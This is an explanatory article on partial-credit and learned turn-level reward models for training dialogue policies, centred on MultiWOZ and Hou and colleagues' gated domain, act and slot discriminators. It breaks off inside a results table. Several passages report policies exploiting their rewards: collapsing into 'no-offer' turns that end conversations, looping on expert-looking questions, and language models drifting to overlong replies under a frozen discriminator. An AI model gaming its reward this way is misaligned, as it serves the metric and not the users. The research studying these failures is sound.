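# Partial-credit reward models for multi-turn dialogue

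## Dialogue policies and the reward at the end of a conversation

A partial-credit reward model is a learned function that gives a conversational system some reward for what it got right in an imperfect turn, an unfinished task or a failed conversation. It is used in reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. In dialogue, the usual reward is a single score at the end of the conversation, called the outcome reward. It is high if the user got what they came for and low if not. Partial-credit models add finer scores to the outcome reward or divide it up.

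### A conversation as a series of decisions

The dialogue policy is the component that learns, and it chooses what the system says or does next. Researchers often model this choice as a Markov decision process, as the survey *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) describes. A turn is one user message and the system's reply or action in response. At each turn, the policy takes an *action* based on the *state*, a summary of the conversation so far. The user responds, the state changes, and the policy receives a *reward*, which may be zero. This repeats until the conversation ends.

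Tuning a policy to the next reward alone would make it short-sighted, so training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given turn to the end. In a conversation of $T$ turns, the return from turn $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. A return of 30 means little by itself: if the policy usually gets 50 from the same state, 30 is a bad result. The *advantage* is that difference, $A_t = G_t - b$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average return from the state. Training pushes the policy towards turns with positive advantage.

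What counts as an action depends on the kind of system. In older, modular systems, the policy works with structured labels instead of text. One component converts the user's sentence into labels, another tracks what the user has asked for, the policy chooses the next action, and a last component writes that action out as a sentence. The action is a dialogue act, a structured label for what an utterance does. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, define a dialogue act as an intent, such as inform or request, plus pairs of slots and values. A slot is an attribute, such as the day of travel or the price range. When the domain, or topic, is added in front, "I need a train on Wednesday" becomes Train-Inform-Day. The set of acts is fixed and fairly small. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, trained policies that represented the state as 392 numbers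 and chose from 300 actions.

A language model's action is the whole reply it writes, not a choice from a fixed list. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this set-up in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. Their state consists of the conversation history and the user's goal, but the policy has access only to the history and must infer the goal from what the user writes. The policy receives one outcome reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn, based, for instance, on whether a maths tutoring session ended in the correct answer.

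In an example from Hou and colleagues, a user wants a train on Wednesday and then a hotel. The system should offer a train and wait for a yes, but it books one immediately and returns a reference number, A9NH. In a modular system, this is the act Train-Book-Ref instead of Train-Inform; a language model would write something like "I've booked your Wednesday train, reference A9NH." Suppose also that the user had to arrive before noon but had not yet said so, that the train arrives at two, that nobody corrects the booking, and that the system then handles the hotel correctly.

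### MultiWOZ, the simulated user and the success reward

Much of the work on modular policies uses MultiWOZ, a dataset from Budzianowski and colleagues. It holds 10,438 written conversations between people playing a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. The conversations cover seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals and police. Annotators labelled the clerk's side with 13 types of dialogue act, and almost 60% of turns contain more than one act, so a turn can easily be partly right and partly wrong.

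A policy that learns by trial and error needs a user who responds to it, which a fixed collection of dialogues can't provide. Real users are expensive, so a program called a user simulator takes their place. The simulator in ConvLab, an open-source platform for such experiments, follows an agenda. According to *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020), it starts from a goal and uses a stack-like structure and elaborate hand-written rules to decide what to bring up next. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop* (2020) explains that the goal consists of constraints (the restaurant must serve Thai food) and requests (the restaurant's phone number). The conversation succeeds if the system has supplied everything the user requested and made a booking that meets the requirements.

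Hou and colleagues simplified the setup further by having the policy and simulator exchange dialogue acts instead of sentences. A rule-based tracker recorded the user's goal without error. Failed conversations therefore resulted from the policy's choice of actions, not from misunderstood language.

Their standard reward for a conversation of $T$ turns is

$$R = \begin{cases} 80 - T & \text{if the conversation succeeds} \\ -40 - T & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

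The reward of 80 and the penalty of 40 follow an older formula. *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) set the reward for success at twice the maximum number of turns and the penalty for failure at that maximum, and subtracted one point per turn to encourage short conversations. Its maximum was 60 turns. Wang, Kwan and Wong (2023), in *Dialog Action-Aware Transformer for Dialog Policy Learning*, applied the formula to MultiWOZ with a maximum of 40.

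If the running example lasts eight turns, it scores −48. The system books the hotel, but the train arrives too late to meet the requirements, so the whole conversation counts as a failure. A system that answers every message with the police station's phone number for eight turns also scores −48. If it stops after five turns, it scores −45, which is better than the running example's score. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018) states the rule for its own, similar simulator: "No reward is given for partially completed tasks."

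The formula can also give a conversation too much reward. If the train had happened to arrive before noon, the conversation would have earned the full 72, with no penalty for the premature booking.

### Why a single score slows learning

Early in training, a policy acts more or less at random, and random conversations almost never succeed. If exactly one of 300 actions were right at each of five turns, random choice would find the whole sequence about once in 2.4 trillion attempts. The real odds are better because several actions are often acceptable, but *BBQ-Networks* (2016) still reports that random exploration tends to fail when rewards are sparse and the action space is large. Its agents learned only after the experimenters had seeded their memory with a few conversations from a simple rule-based system that occasionally succeeded.

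How bad this gets depends on the rest of the set-up. Wang, Kwan and Wong's plain baseline ended training with a success rate of 4%, while Hou and colleagues' plain baseline, with the same form of reward, reached 84%. The experiments differ in the actions available to the policy, among other things, so the gap has no single explanation, but the second result shows that an end-of-conversation reward can be enough. Prior knowledge also helps. When Wang, Kwan and Wong replaced the plain network with one pretrained to predict the next dialogue act, it reached 84% with the same reward.

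The other difficulty is credit assignment, working out how much each turn contributed to the result, and it remains after the policy has begun to succeed occasionally. In the running example, with no discounting, the return from turn 1, the premature booking, is −48. The return from turn 7, where the system correctly books the hotel, is −42. This six-point difference comes entirely from the length penalty, so the returns don't otherwise distinguish the good turn from the bad one. Discounting makes the problem worse. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value that Wang, Kwan and Wong used, the final −40 shrinks to about −19 by turn 1 but counts in full at the last turn, so the correct hotel booking is penalized more than the premature booking.

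A policy can still learn from the outcome reward to avoid premature bookings, because conversations with one fail more often and so have a lower average return, but this takes many conversations. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) criticises the outcome reward for neglecting the quality of individual turns, and adds a turn-level reward that scores each turn using hand-written rules. The system earns a positive score when it asks for a slot it has not asked for before, successfully provides an entity such as a hotel, or answers all of the user's additional questions, and a negative score otherwise. Such rules are quick to write for hotels and trains but much harder to write for maths tutoring, which is one reason to learn the scores instead.

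Three training algorithms recur in this work, and each depends on the reward in its own way.

Deep Q-Network (DQN) trains a network to predict the return of each possible action in a given state. The policy takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from an occasional random choice. Each update draws past turns from a replay buffer and moves the prediction for each one towards that turn's reward plus the discounted best prediction for the next state. A score at the end of a conversation therefore propagates back to earlier predictions one turn at a time.

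Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) directly changes the policy's probabilities, making turns with positive advantage more likely and turns with negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one update. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state, and its prediction serves as the baseline.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It generates several rollouts (complete conversations by the current policy) from the same start, then calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If only the outcome is rewarded, every turn in a rollout gets the same advantage, and if all the rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

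### Language models in long conversations

Language models start from a far better position than a blank network with 300 actions because they can already hold a conversation, but they are still noticeably worse at a task when they receive it in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split about 600 instructions into "shards". The instructions came from existing benchmarks in six areas, including Python code, database queries and school maths. A simulated user revealed at most one shard per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7 to 62.9 out of 100 on writing calls to software tools, the task most similar to booking a train. Rewording explains little of the drop, since the models kept about 95% of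 their original performance when they received all the shards in a single message.

The form of the drop in performance matters for training. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to around 50 points. So the models often failed at tasks they could complete in other runs from the same start. This is close to the best case for GRPO, which needs some rollouts to succeed and others to fail.

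Among other causes, Laban and colleagues found that the models answered too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers when the missing facts arrived. Booking a train before the user has confirmed it is the same mistake. The scoring was lenient about early wrong answers. In the conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues explain that a conversation's score is that of its best answer attempt, so a model had several tries in the multi-turn setting and one in the single-turn setting.

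Newer models lose less. In a retest by Laban's team, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, The Decoder reported in February 2026 in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In September, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of task in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and the much older GPT-4o lost 0.193. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a November benchmark of tool-using agents, scores were 2 to 16 points lower on second follow-up requests than on opening ones; Opus 4.8 went from 74.7% to 68.6%. The language model that graded the answers could not check evidence from earlier subtasks, so some of that decline may come from the grading.

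Researchers disagree about what the drop means. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a mismatch between what users intend and what models take them to intend, not to a lack of ability in the models. This fits the finding that good runs stay nearly as good. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had each model learn from its own answers to the complete instruction, and models of 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 92–100% of their single-turn performance. This method is a strong alternative to partial credit when a complete instruction is available, as it is in the sharded benchmark but often isn't in real conversations.

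The best evidence that credit assignment matters for language models comes from a further experiment by Li and colleagues. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the full instruction. They replaced each earlier reply in turn with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages and let the model write its later replies afresh. Of the 157 conversations with a pass-or-fail task, 76 (48%) contained at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. Of all the replies tested, replacing 58% made no difference and replacing 11% made the result worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to its effect, which counts against using a discount factor to assign blame.

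The 48% probably overestimates how often one reply ruins a conversation. Li and colleagues picked conversations that had gone badly, and a bad conversation sometimes goes better when it is run again. In a control on 40 conversations with one small model, replacing a reply raised the score by 0.085 more than a plain rerun did, a modest but real effect.

### Three meanings of partial credit

Researchers use "partial credit" and its near-synonyms for three different things, and the premature booking fares differently under each.

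A reward model can give credit for parts of a turn. If the system books a train when trains are the right topic but booking is the wrong action, the turn earns some credit for its domain and none for its act. Hou and colleagues' reward model works roughly this way, scoring domain, act and slot separately.

A reward can give credit for each part of the task that is completed. The user wanted a train and a hotel but got only a suitable hotel, so the conversation might earn half credit, where the success reward gives −48. Partial credit distinguishes this conversation from one that spends eight turns giving out police phone numbers. The policy still has to discover which turn caused the train request to fail, because the credit applies to the whole conversation.

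Credit can also mean a *turn's share in the final result*. The booking caused the conversation to fail, so the booking turn should get most of the blame and the hotel turns little or none. A person or model then has to estimate what would have happened if the system had waited for an answer.

These kinds of credit can give different results. Suppose that, by luck, the train does arrive before noon. Credit for parts of the task gives full marks. A share in the final result may well reward the booking turn, since it got the user a suitable train and saved a turn. Only a score for the parts of the turn still marks the booking as wrong, because it compares the booking with what a careful clerk would have done.

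## Rewarding turns that resemble human experts' turns

Hand-written turn scores require someone to define a good turn in advance. The first learned turn-level rewards avoided this by using recorded conversations between people. MultiWOZ contains thousands of decisions by human clerks, and a reward model can learn from them how a clerk usually acts in a given state. A turn earns more reward the more likely it is to have come from a human expert in the same state. In the running example, a clerk who hears "I need a train on Wednesday" would normally offer a train, so the premature booking gets a low score at turn 1, long before the conversation fails.

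### Inverse reinforcement learning and the discriminator

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of experts and looks for a reward that would explain it. The method assumes, as *Dialogue Generation* (2018) puts it, that the expert acts near-optimally with respect to some unknown reward function. In the formulation that Hou and colleagues use, the reward $R$ must satisfy

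$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_E}[R(s,a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[R(s,a)]$$

where $\pi_E$ is the experts' policy and $\pi$ is the system's. In words, the experts' actions must earn at least as much on average as the system's actions in the same states.

Many rewards pass this test, including one that gives zero to everything. Experts also make mistakes, and *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing* (2022) warns that these mistakes may make it impossible to recover a unique reward from their behaviour. Most early methods were also slow because they ran a full round of reinforcement learning at each step of the search for a reward.

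Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) offered a cheaper approach with two networks. The generator is the policy itself. The discriminator is a classifier that receives a state and an action and estimates the probability, $D(s,a)$, that they came from an expert. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy talks to the user simulator, and the program records each state and action.
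2. The program draws states and actions from the human conversations.
3. The discriminator learns to tell the two sets apart.
4. The policy receives a reward that rises with $D$, and an algorithm such as PPO updates it.

The discriminator learns by minimising the loss

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

An expert turn with $D = 0.9$ contributes only 0.11 to this loss, while one with $D = 0.1$ contributes 2.3. The best possible discriminator has a simple form, which *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives:

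$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the experts and the policy produce that state and action. Suppose both face the opening train request equally often. Experts offer a train 60% of the time and book one immediately 2% of the time, while the policy offers one 20% of the time and books one immediately 30% of the time. Offering a train then scores 0.75 and booking immediately scores 0.06. These scores depend on the current policy. If the policy came to match the experts exactly, every turn would score 0.5 and the reward would no longer distinguish one turn from another.

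### Four designs for dialogue

Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, used a discriminator's output as the only reward for a dialogue policy. The discriminator took the whole conversation as input and estimated the probability that it was a successful conversation by a human agent. The policy received this probability as its reward after the last turn. The experiments used a smaller dataset than MultiWOZ, with 1,612 training conversations about finding restaurants, and a simulator trained on the same data. After 6,000 simulated conversations, the success rate was 7.4% above that of the pretrained policy, compared with a gain of 4.2% from a hand-designed reward that gave points for each slot. Training the discriminator on only 100 or 250 successful conversations produced no real improvement.

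This design replaced the hand-written definition of success but still gave one score per conversation, so it did little for credit assignment. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, moved the score to the turn. They also dropped the probability and its logarithms. Their reward model $f$ gives any real number, and training maximises the gap between its average on human turns and its average on the policy's turns:

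$$J_f = \mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[f(s,a)]$$

The reward for a turn is $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)$. The term $-\log \pi(a|s)$ is larger for actions the policy rarely chooses, which encourages the policy to keep exploring.

On MultiWOZ, with the rule-based simulator, this policy succeeded in 86.5% of conversations, compared with 61.2% for Liu and Lane's method and 59.1% for the same PPO policy with the usual hand-made reward at the end of the conversation. Takanobu and colleagues also tested a version that added up the learned turn rewards and gave the total at the last turn, which succeeded in 76.4%. So about 10 of the 27 points gained over the hand-made reward came from giving the scores turn by turn, and the other 17 came from using learned scores instead of hand-made ones. With a neural simulator, which often gave unreasonable replies, the advantage almost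 disappeared, with success rates of 19.7% for the learned reward and 18.3% for the hand-made one.

Both of these methods train the reward model and the policy together. Li, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, separated the two stages. An auxiliary generator turned random noise into made-up states and actions, and the discriminator learned to distinguish them from human ones. It also learned to reject real states paired with the wrong action. The researchers then discarded the generator, froze the discriminator and trained the policy with

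$$r = r_{\text{hand}} + \log D(s,a)$$

where $r_{\text{hand}}$ is the usual hand-made reward. A DQN policy reached 98.5% success with this reward and 87.0% with the hand-made reward alone, and its conversations were about four turns shorter. Likeness to experts is therefore only an addition here, and the result does not show that it would be enough by itself. The frozen model did carry over to a new topic. When trained without any hotel conversations, it still helped a policy that had to book hotels.

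Li and colleagues also tried joint training, including Takanobu's method, but it levelled off at about 81%, worse than training the policy only to copy human turns. They point out that Takanobu's policy had half as many actions to choose from and could select several at once, which makes success easier. Comparing absolute figures across these papers reveals little, since Li's hand-made baseline scored slightly higher than Takanobu's best system. Hou and colleagues later kept the frozen discriminator but split it into separate ones for domain, act and slot.

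All three designs need examples of bad turns, and the two on MultiWOZ also need human conversations with every state and action labelled. *Semi-Supervised Dialogue Policy Learning via Stochastic Reward Estimation* (Huang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) needs no bad turns and allows some action labels to be missing. It trains a model to predict how expert conversations progress, and the reward is the log-probability of the policy's action under that model. A second model fills in missing action labels by inferring each action from the clerk's sentence and the resulting change of state. This model gives similar vectors to actions that have similar effects on the conversation.

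When only 10% of the conversations had action labels, Huang's system succeeded 81.8% of the time. Takanobu's method succeeded 58.4% of the time when a standard technique filled in the missing labels, and 71.1% when it used Huang's action vectors. So a little over half of the improvement came from the better representation of actions, and the rest came from the new reward. When the other 90% of conversations had only text and no labels of any kind, Huang's system succeeded 72.4% of the time, and Takanobu's method with the standard technique succeeded 50.2% of the time.

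### Joint training or a frozen reward model

When a policy trains alongside its discriminator, the reward can switch from favoring one answer to favoring another as the policy changes, even though neither answer has become better or worse. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove that if the discriminator compares two replies to the same prompt, its ideal score for a reply is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's frequency to the policy's frequency, plus a constant. In their example, the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the policy does the reverse. A then scores 2.77 more than B. Once the policy matches the expert, the difference is zero. If the policy overshoots and gives A 95% of the time, B scores 1.56 more than A.

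In theory, training converges to the expert's frequencies, but in practice each network makes large, noisy updates in response to the other, and a critic's predictions go out of date because they are based on earlier rewards. Liu and Lane saw more variance than with a hand-made reward until both networks were close to convergence. Also, if the policy stops making a mistake for a while, the mistake disappears from the training examples, and the discriminator may no longer penalise it when it returns.

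Another danger is that the policy settles on a few actions that score well. In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (2023), Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues retrained Takanobu's system and found this problem. After 10 of the 50 training epochs, the system's success rate began to fall because more and more conversations ended with the act "no-offer", which tells the user that nothing matches. The simulator ends the conversation when it receives this act. The decline did not occur when the researchers removed human conversations containing "no-offer" from the data.

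Freezing the reward model gives the policy a fixed objective and lets researchers inspect the model before they use it. Li and colleagues add that freezing allows the use of algorithms such as DQN, which learn from stored turns whose rewards would go out of date if the reward model kept changing. This advantage is limited, because Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues had already trained simulated robots from stored experience with a changing discriminator in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). They recalculated the reward each time they drew an old step from storage.

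A frozen reward model can't be corrected once the policy begins to exploit its errors. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained language models to resemble GPT-5-Chat. With a frozen discriminator, replies grew to as much as 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps and no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator was trained jointly with the model, the model remained stable for thousands of steps. Li and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their policy had only 300 actions, and so had far fewer ways than a language model to leave the range in which a frozen discriminator is reliable. Their policy also had a success reward, which helped keep it from drifting.

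As a compromise for language models, Ma and colleagues kept updating the discriminator but took half of its comparisons from earlier versions of the policy. This raised results by 1 to 2 percentage points over training on fresh comparisons only, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

### Does likeness to experts deserve reward?

The argument behind all of these designs is short:

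1. Human experts act well.
2. A model can measure how much a turn resembles what an expert would do in the same state.
3. Therefore a turn deserves reward to the extent that it resembles an expert's.

The claim about experts is roughly true of MultiWOZ. Only 75.0% of its human conversations succeed by the usual test, but their bookings meet 95% of the requirements. Some of the failures probably occurred because the people playing tourists forgot to ask for everything on their list. The experts only have to be better than the policy at its current stage of training.

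The evidence on measurement is more indirect. In Takanobu's system, the learned return averaged 11.2 for successful conversations and −71.6 for failed ones. Liu and Lane's best discriminator correctly classified 71% of test conversations as successes or failures. These figures show that the scores follow success across whole conversations, but not that the score of any particular turn is right, which credit assignment requires.

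Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, and three kinds of turn show why.

An accurate discriminator gives a score near zero to a good turn that no expert used. For example, the system might answer the train request by offering a train together with a hotel near the station, which no clerk in the data ever did. Liu and Lane recognised that as a policy improves, its conversations may be as good as the human ones but look different, and the reward then discourages them. They asked simulated users for feedback in 10% or 20% of conversations and added the ones the users liked to the positive examples, which raised the success rate. Huang's action vectors also help, because an unfamiliar action can earn credit if it moves the conversation forward as a familiar one would. Li's mixed reward is the strongest answer to this objection. A turn with $D = 0.01$ lowers the reward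 by 4.6 points, while success adds 80, so an unusual turn that reliably leads to success is still worth taking. But this answer abandons the idea that resembling an expert makes a turn good, since turns are now judged by whether they lead to success and resemblance only guides the search.

A common but useless turn has the opposite problem. Clerks often ask "anything else?", so the question looks expert-like even when it achieves nothing. Whether a policy learns to repeat it depends on the formula that converts $D$ into a reward. If the question has $D = 0.5$ and the formula is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, ten extra repetitions add 6.9 points before discounting. If the formula is $\log D$, which is never positive, they subtract 6.9 points. Kostrikov and colleagues show that, in general, rewards that are always positive encourage a policy to go round in loops, while rewards that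 are always negative encourage it to finish early. They suggest also learning a reward for the state after the end, so that the discriminator also scores the decision to stop.

Shimoyama and colleagues trained Takanobu's dialogue reward model on human turns alone, froze it and trained a policy on it. The policy increasingly got stuck in loops, such as repeatedly asking "Would you like to try abc restaurant?" while the user kept asking for details. Joint training reduced the loops, because a turn that the policy overuses becomes more frequent than in the human data and loses its reward. A frozen reward with a penalty of 30,000 for repeating the same action in the same state worked better still, and avoided the collapse into "no-offer". The test is a little unfair to frozen rewards in general, since the first version was not trained to give any turn a low score. Neither remedy detects useless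 turns. Joint training only reduces "anything else?" to its human frequency, and the penalty only stops exact repetition.

The reward is also unhelpful in states that experts never reach. After the premature booking, the user might object, "I didn't ask you to book that." If no clerk ever booked too early, the data contains no example of apologising and cancelling. The formula for the best discriminator gives $D = 0$ to every action in such a state, so good and bad recoveries get the same reward. A real network will produce more or less arbitrary scores there.

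The policy can learn to avoid states where its turns score low, because those scores reduce the return of the turn that led there. This is an advantage over copying experts' actions directly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the losses from plain copying can grow with the square of the task's length, and that a learned reward lets a policy depart from the demonstrations while keeping to their apparent intent. But users can change their minds or misunderstand, so avoiding these states isn't enough, and the policy needs another source of reward to learn how to recover.

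### What has replaced it

*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) treated inverse reinforcement learning as one of two main ways to obtain denser rewards from expert dialogues. It is no longer a main method. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes people's preferences between replies as the most widely used subjective feedback, alongside automatic checks for tasks with a verifiable answer. For conversation, many researchers have gone back to rewarding the final result. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), for example, trains a language model by self-play and rewards it for the outcome of the conversation. Other methods derive turn-level rewards from such a final score. The change is probably partly because language models already learn to write like people before reinforcement learning begins, so a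 reward for human likeness adds less.

When researchers still reward resemblance to an expert, the expert is often a stronger model. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, this kind of reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 50.0 to 52.1 on a test graded by GPT-4o, while ordinary training on GPT-5-Chat's replies raised it to 50.6. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes a rubric-based approach to the same problem of learning from a teacher's text. Researchers have also returned to the idea for mathematical and other reasoning where no program can check the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a policy and a critic together on expert answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns scores for parts of a chain of reasoning, and *rePIRL* (2026) learns them for individual tokens. Its reason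 for recovering a reward instead of imitating the expert directly, which would be simpler, is that researchers can combine the recovered reward with one built for questions that the expert handles badly.

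## Scoring a turn by its domain, act and slot

The discriminators described so far give each turn a single number. If the user asks for a train on Wednesday, booking one without asking anything further and reading out the police station's phone number could both score close to zero, even though only the booking concerns trains. In June 2021, Hou and colleagues presented a reward model that distinguishes these two mistakes by using three discriminators, one each for the turn's domain, act and slot. The act counts only if the domain is right, and the slot counts only if the act is right. Hou and colleagues open with the example of the premature booking, Train-Book-Ref, which they say should earn reward only for its domain.

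Other researchers had already used the structure of dialogue acts to simplify the policy's choice. In feudal reinforcement learning, described in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, one policy picks a subset of the actions and a second picks an action from it. Hou and colleagues appear to have been the first to put the structure into the reward instead, which leaves the policy's design unchanged.

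### Three discriminators and how they learn

The reward model first passes the state, which consists of 392 yes-or-no values, through three small networks in parallel. Each network compresses the state into 64 numbers. The results are the sub-states $s_d$, $s_a$ and $s_s$, for domain, act and slot.

The three networks learn from two tasks. A decoder has to rebuild the original 392 values from the three sub-states together, which keeps the networks from throwing useful information away. Each sub-state also has to predict its own part of the action that the human clerk took. For the domain, the predicted probability is

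$$p(a_d \mid s_d) = \frac{\exp(s_d^\top W_d\, a_d)}{\sum_{a} \exp(s_d^\top W_d\, a)}$$

where $a_d$ is the clerk's domain, $W_d$ is a learned matrix and the sum runs over all domains. The loss falls as this probability rises. After "I need a train on Wednesday", the domain sub-state should make Train likely and the act sub-state should make Inform likely. The program also adds random noise to the sub-states during training to help the model generalise.

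The sub-states specialise only to the extent that the prediction tasks cause them to. No term in the loss prevents the domain sub-state from also carrying information about the act, although Hou and colleagues call the sub-states disentangled.

A fixed matrix splits each action into its domain, act and slot without any learning, so Train-Book-Ref becomes Train, Book and Ref. Li and colleagues had already written actions in three such segments when they tested their reward model on hotels, a domain absent from its training data, because the segments let it recognise Request or Price from other domains. Their discriminator still returned one score for the whole turn.

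The rule doesn't clearly cover turns that have two domains and two acts. Li and colleagues' list of 300 actions includes frequent combinations, such as giving an attraction's address and asking about a hotel's internet in the same turn. Hou and colleagues follow the same set-up and describe each part of an action as a single label, but they don't explain how they split such a turn.

The discriminators need bad turns to learn from, and generators make these up. Four generators receive the same random noise. Three of them produce false sub-states, and the fourth picks a false action, which the same rule then splits into three. Each discriminator receives one sub-state with the matching part of the action and learns to tell human pairs from generated ones, using the same loss as the single discriminators before it. (The published equation has $1 - \log D$ where that loss has $\log(1 - D)$, almost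 certainly a misprint.)

When Hou and colleagues trained all the networks at once, the discriminators became insensitive to their own levels. They therefore trained one generator-discriminator pair with the others frozen, then two pairs, then all three. They also updated the generators five times as often as the discriminators, because the generators were weaker. Policy training uses only the trained discriminators, which stay fixed.

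The domain, act and slot levels have to be connected because each discriminator scores its own part of the action without access to the other two. For example, Train-Inform-Arrive and Hotel-Inform-Arrive have the same act and slot, so the act and slot discriminators can't distinguish between them, even when the user asked about trains.

### Gates between the levels

Let $y_d$, $y_a$ and $y_s$ be the outputs of the three discriminators, each between 0 and 1. A gate connects each level to the next. It is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns the reward $x$ for one level into a factor between 0 and 1 for the level below:

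$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(x + b)}}$$

The domain reward is $R_d = y_d$, the act reward is $R_a = y_a\, g(R_d)$, and the slot reward is $R_s = y_s\, g(R_a)$. If the domain reward is low, the gate for the act is nearly closed, so $R_a$ is close to zero even when $y_a is high. The low $R_a$ then closes the gate for the slot. The constant $\tau$ sets how abruptly a gate opens, and $b$ sets the reward level at which it opens. Since the rewards are never negative, $b$ has to be below zero for a gate to close. At $b = 0$, a gate would always be at least half open.

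Hou and colleagues tried two ways of turning the three rewards into one. *SeqPrd* uses $R_s$ alone, which already depends on the other two through the gates. *SeqAvg* takes the mean of $R_d$, $R_a$ and $R_s$. They don't give their values for $\tau$ and $b$, so the table below uses illustrative values of $\tau = 10$ and $b = -0.5$ and invented discriminator scores.

| Turn | $y_d$, $y_a$, $y_s$ | SeqPrd | SeqAvg |
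|---|---|---|---|
| All parts right | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Wrong slot | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Wrong act | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Wrong domain | 0.05, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The premature booking has the wrong act. Its domain score of 0.95 sets the first gate to 0.99, so $R_a$ is 0.10 × 0.99, or about 0.10. This low $R_a$ sets the second gate to 0.018, so $R_s$ is 0.90 × 0.018, or about 0.02.

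In *Imperfect also Deserves Reward*, SeqAvg gives a partly correct turn partial credit, with each further level that the policy gets right adding roughly 0.3. Without the gates, a plain average of the discriminator scores would give 0.62 to the turn with the wrong domain and 0.65 to the turn with the wrong act, which hardly separates them.

SeqPrd gives almost no partial credit. A turn about trains with the wrong act earns 0.02, and a turn about the wrong topic earns 0.01. Hou and colleagues note that this version pushes the reward to nearly 1 or 0. A smaller $\tau$ would make the rewards less extreme, but it would also lower the reward for a fully correct turn. With $\tau = 2$, the premature booking would earn 0.27 and the fully correct turn 0.51.

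The gates don't check whether the domain, act and slot belong together. Suppose that in some state clerks either tell the user when the train arrives (Train-Inform-Arrive) or ask which area the hotel should be in (Hotel-Request-Area). If a system instead asks when the train should arrive (Train-Request-Arrive), its domain, act and slot are each common in that state. All three discriminators may score it highly even if no clerk ever asks that question there.

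The program adds the combined score to the ordinary reward at every turn. This bonus is at most 1 point, compared with 80 for success and −40 for failure. Each turn also carries a one-point penalty, so a policy gains nothing by prolonging a conversation with expert-looking turns, although a bonus like this can still change which policy is best. The bonus helps early in training, probably because it ranks the actions while every conversation still fails.

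### Results with DQN and PPO

Hou and colleagues tested the rewards on MultiWOZ with three kinds of policy: DQN, DQN warm-started on human turns, and PPO. The PPO policy started out trained to imitate human turns and already succeeded about 33% of the time. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Reward | DQN | Warm-started DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 84.3% | 67.8% | 86.1% |
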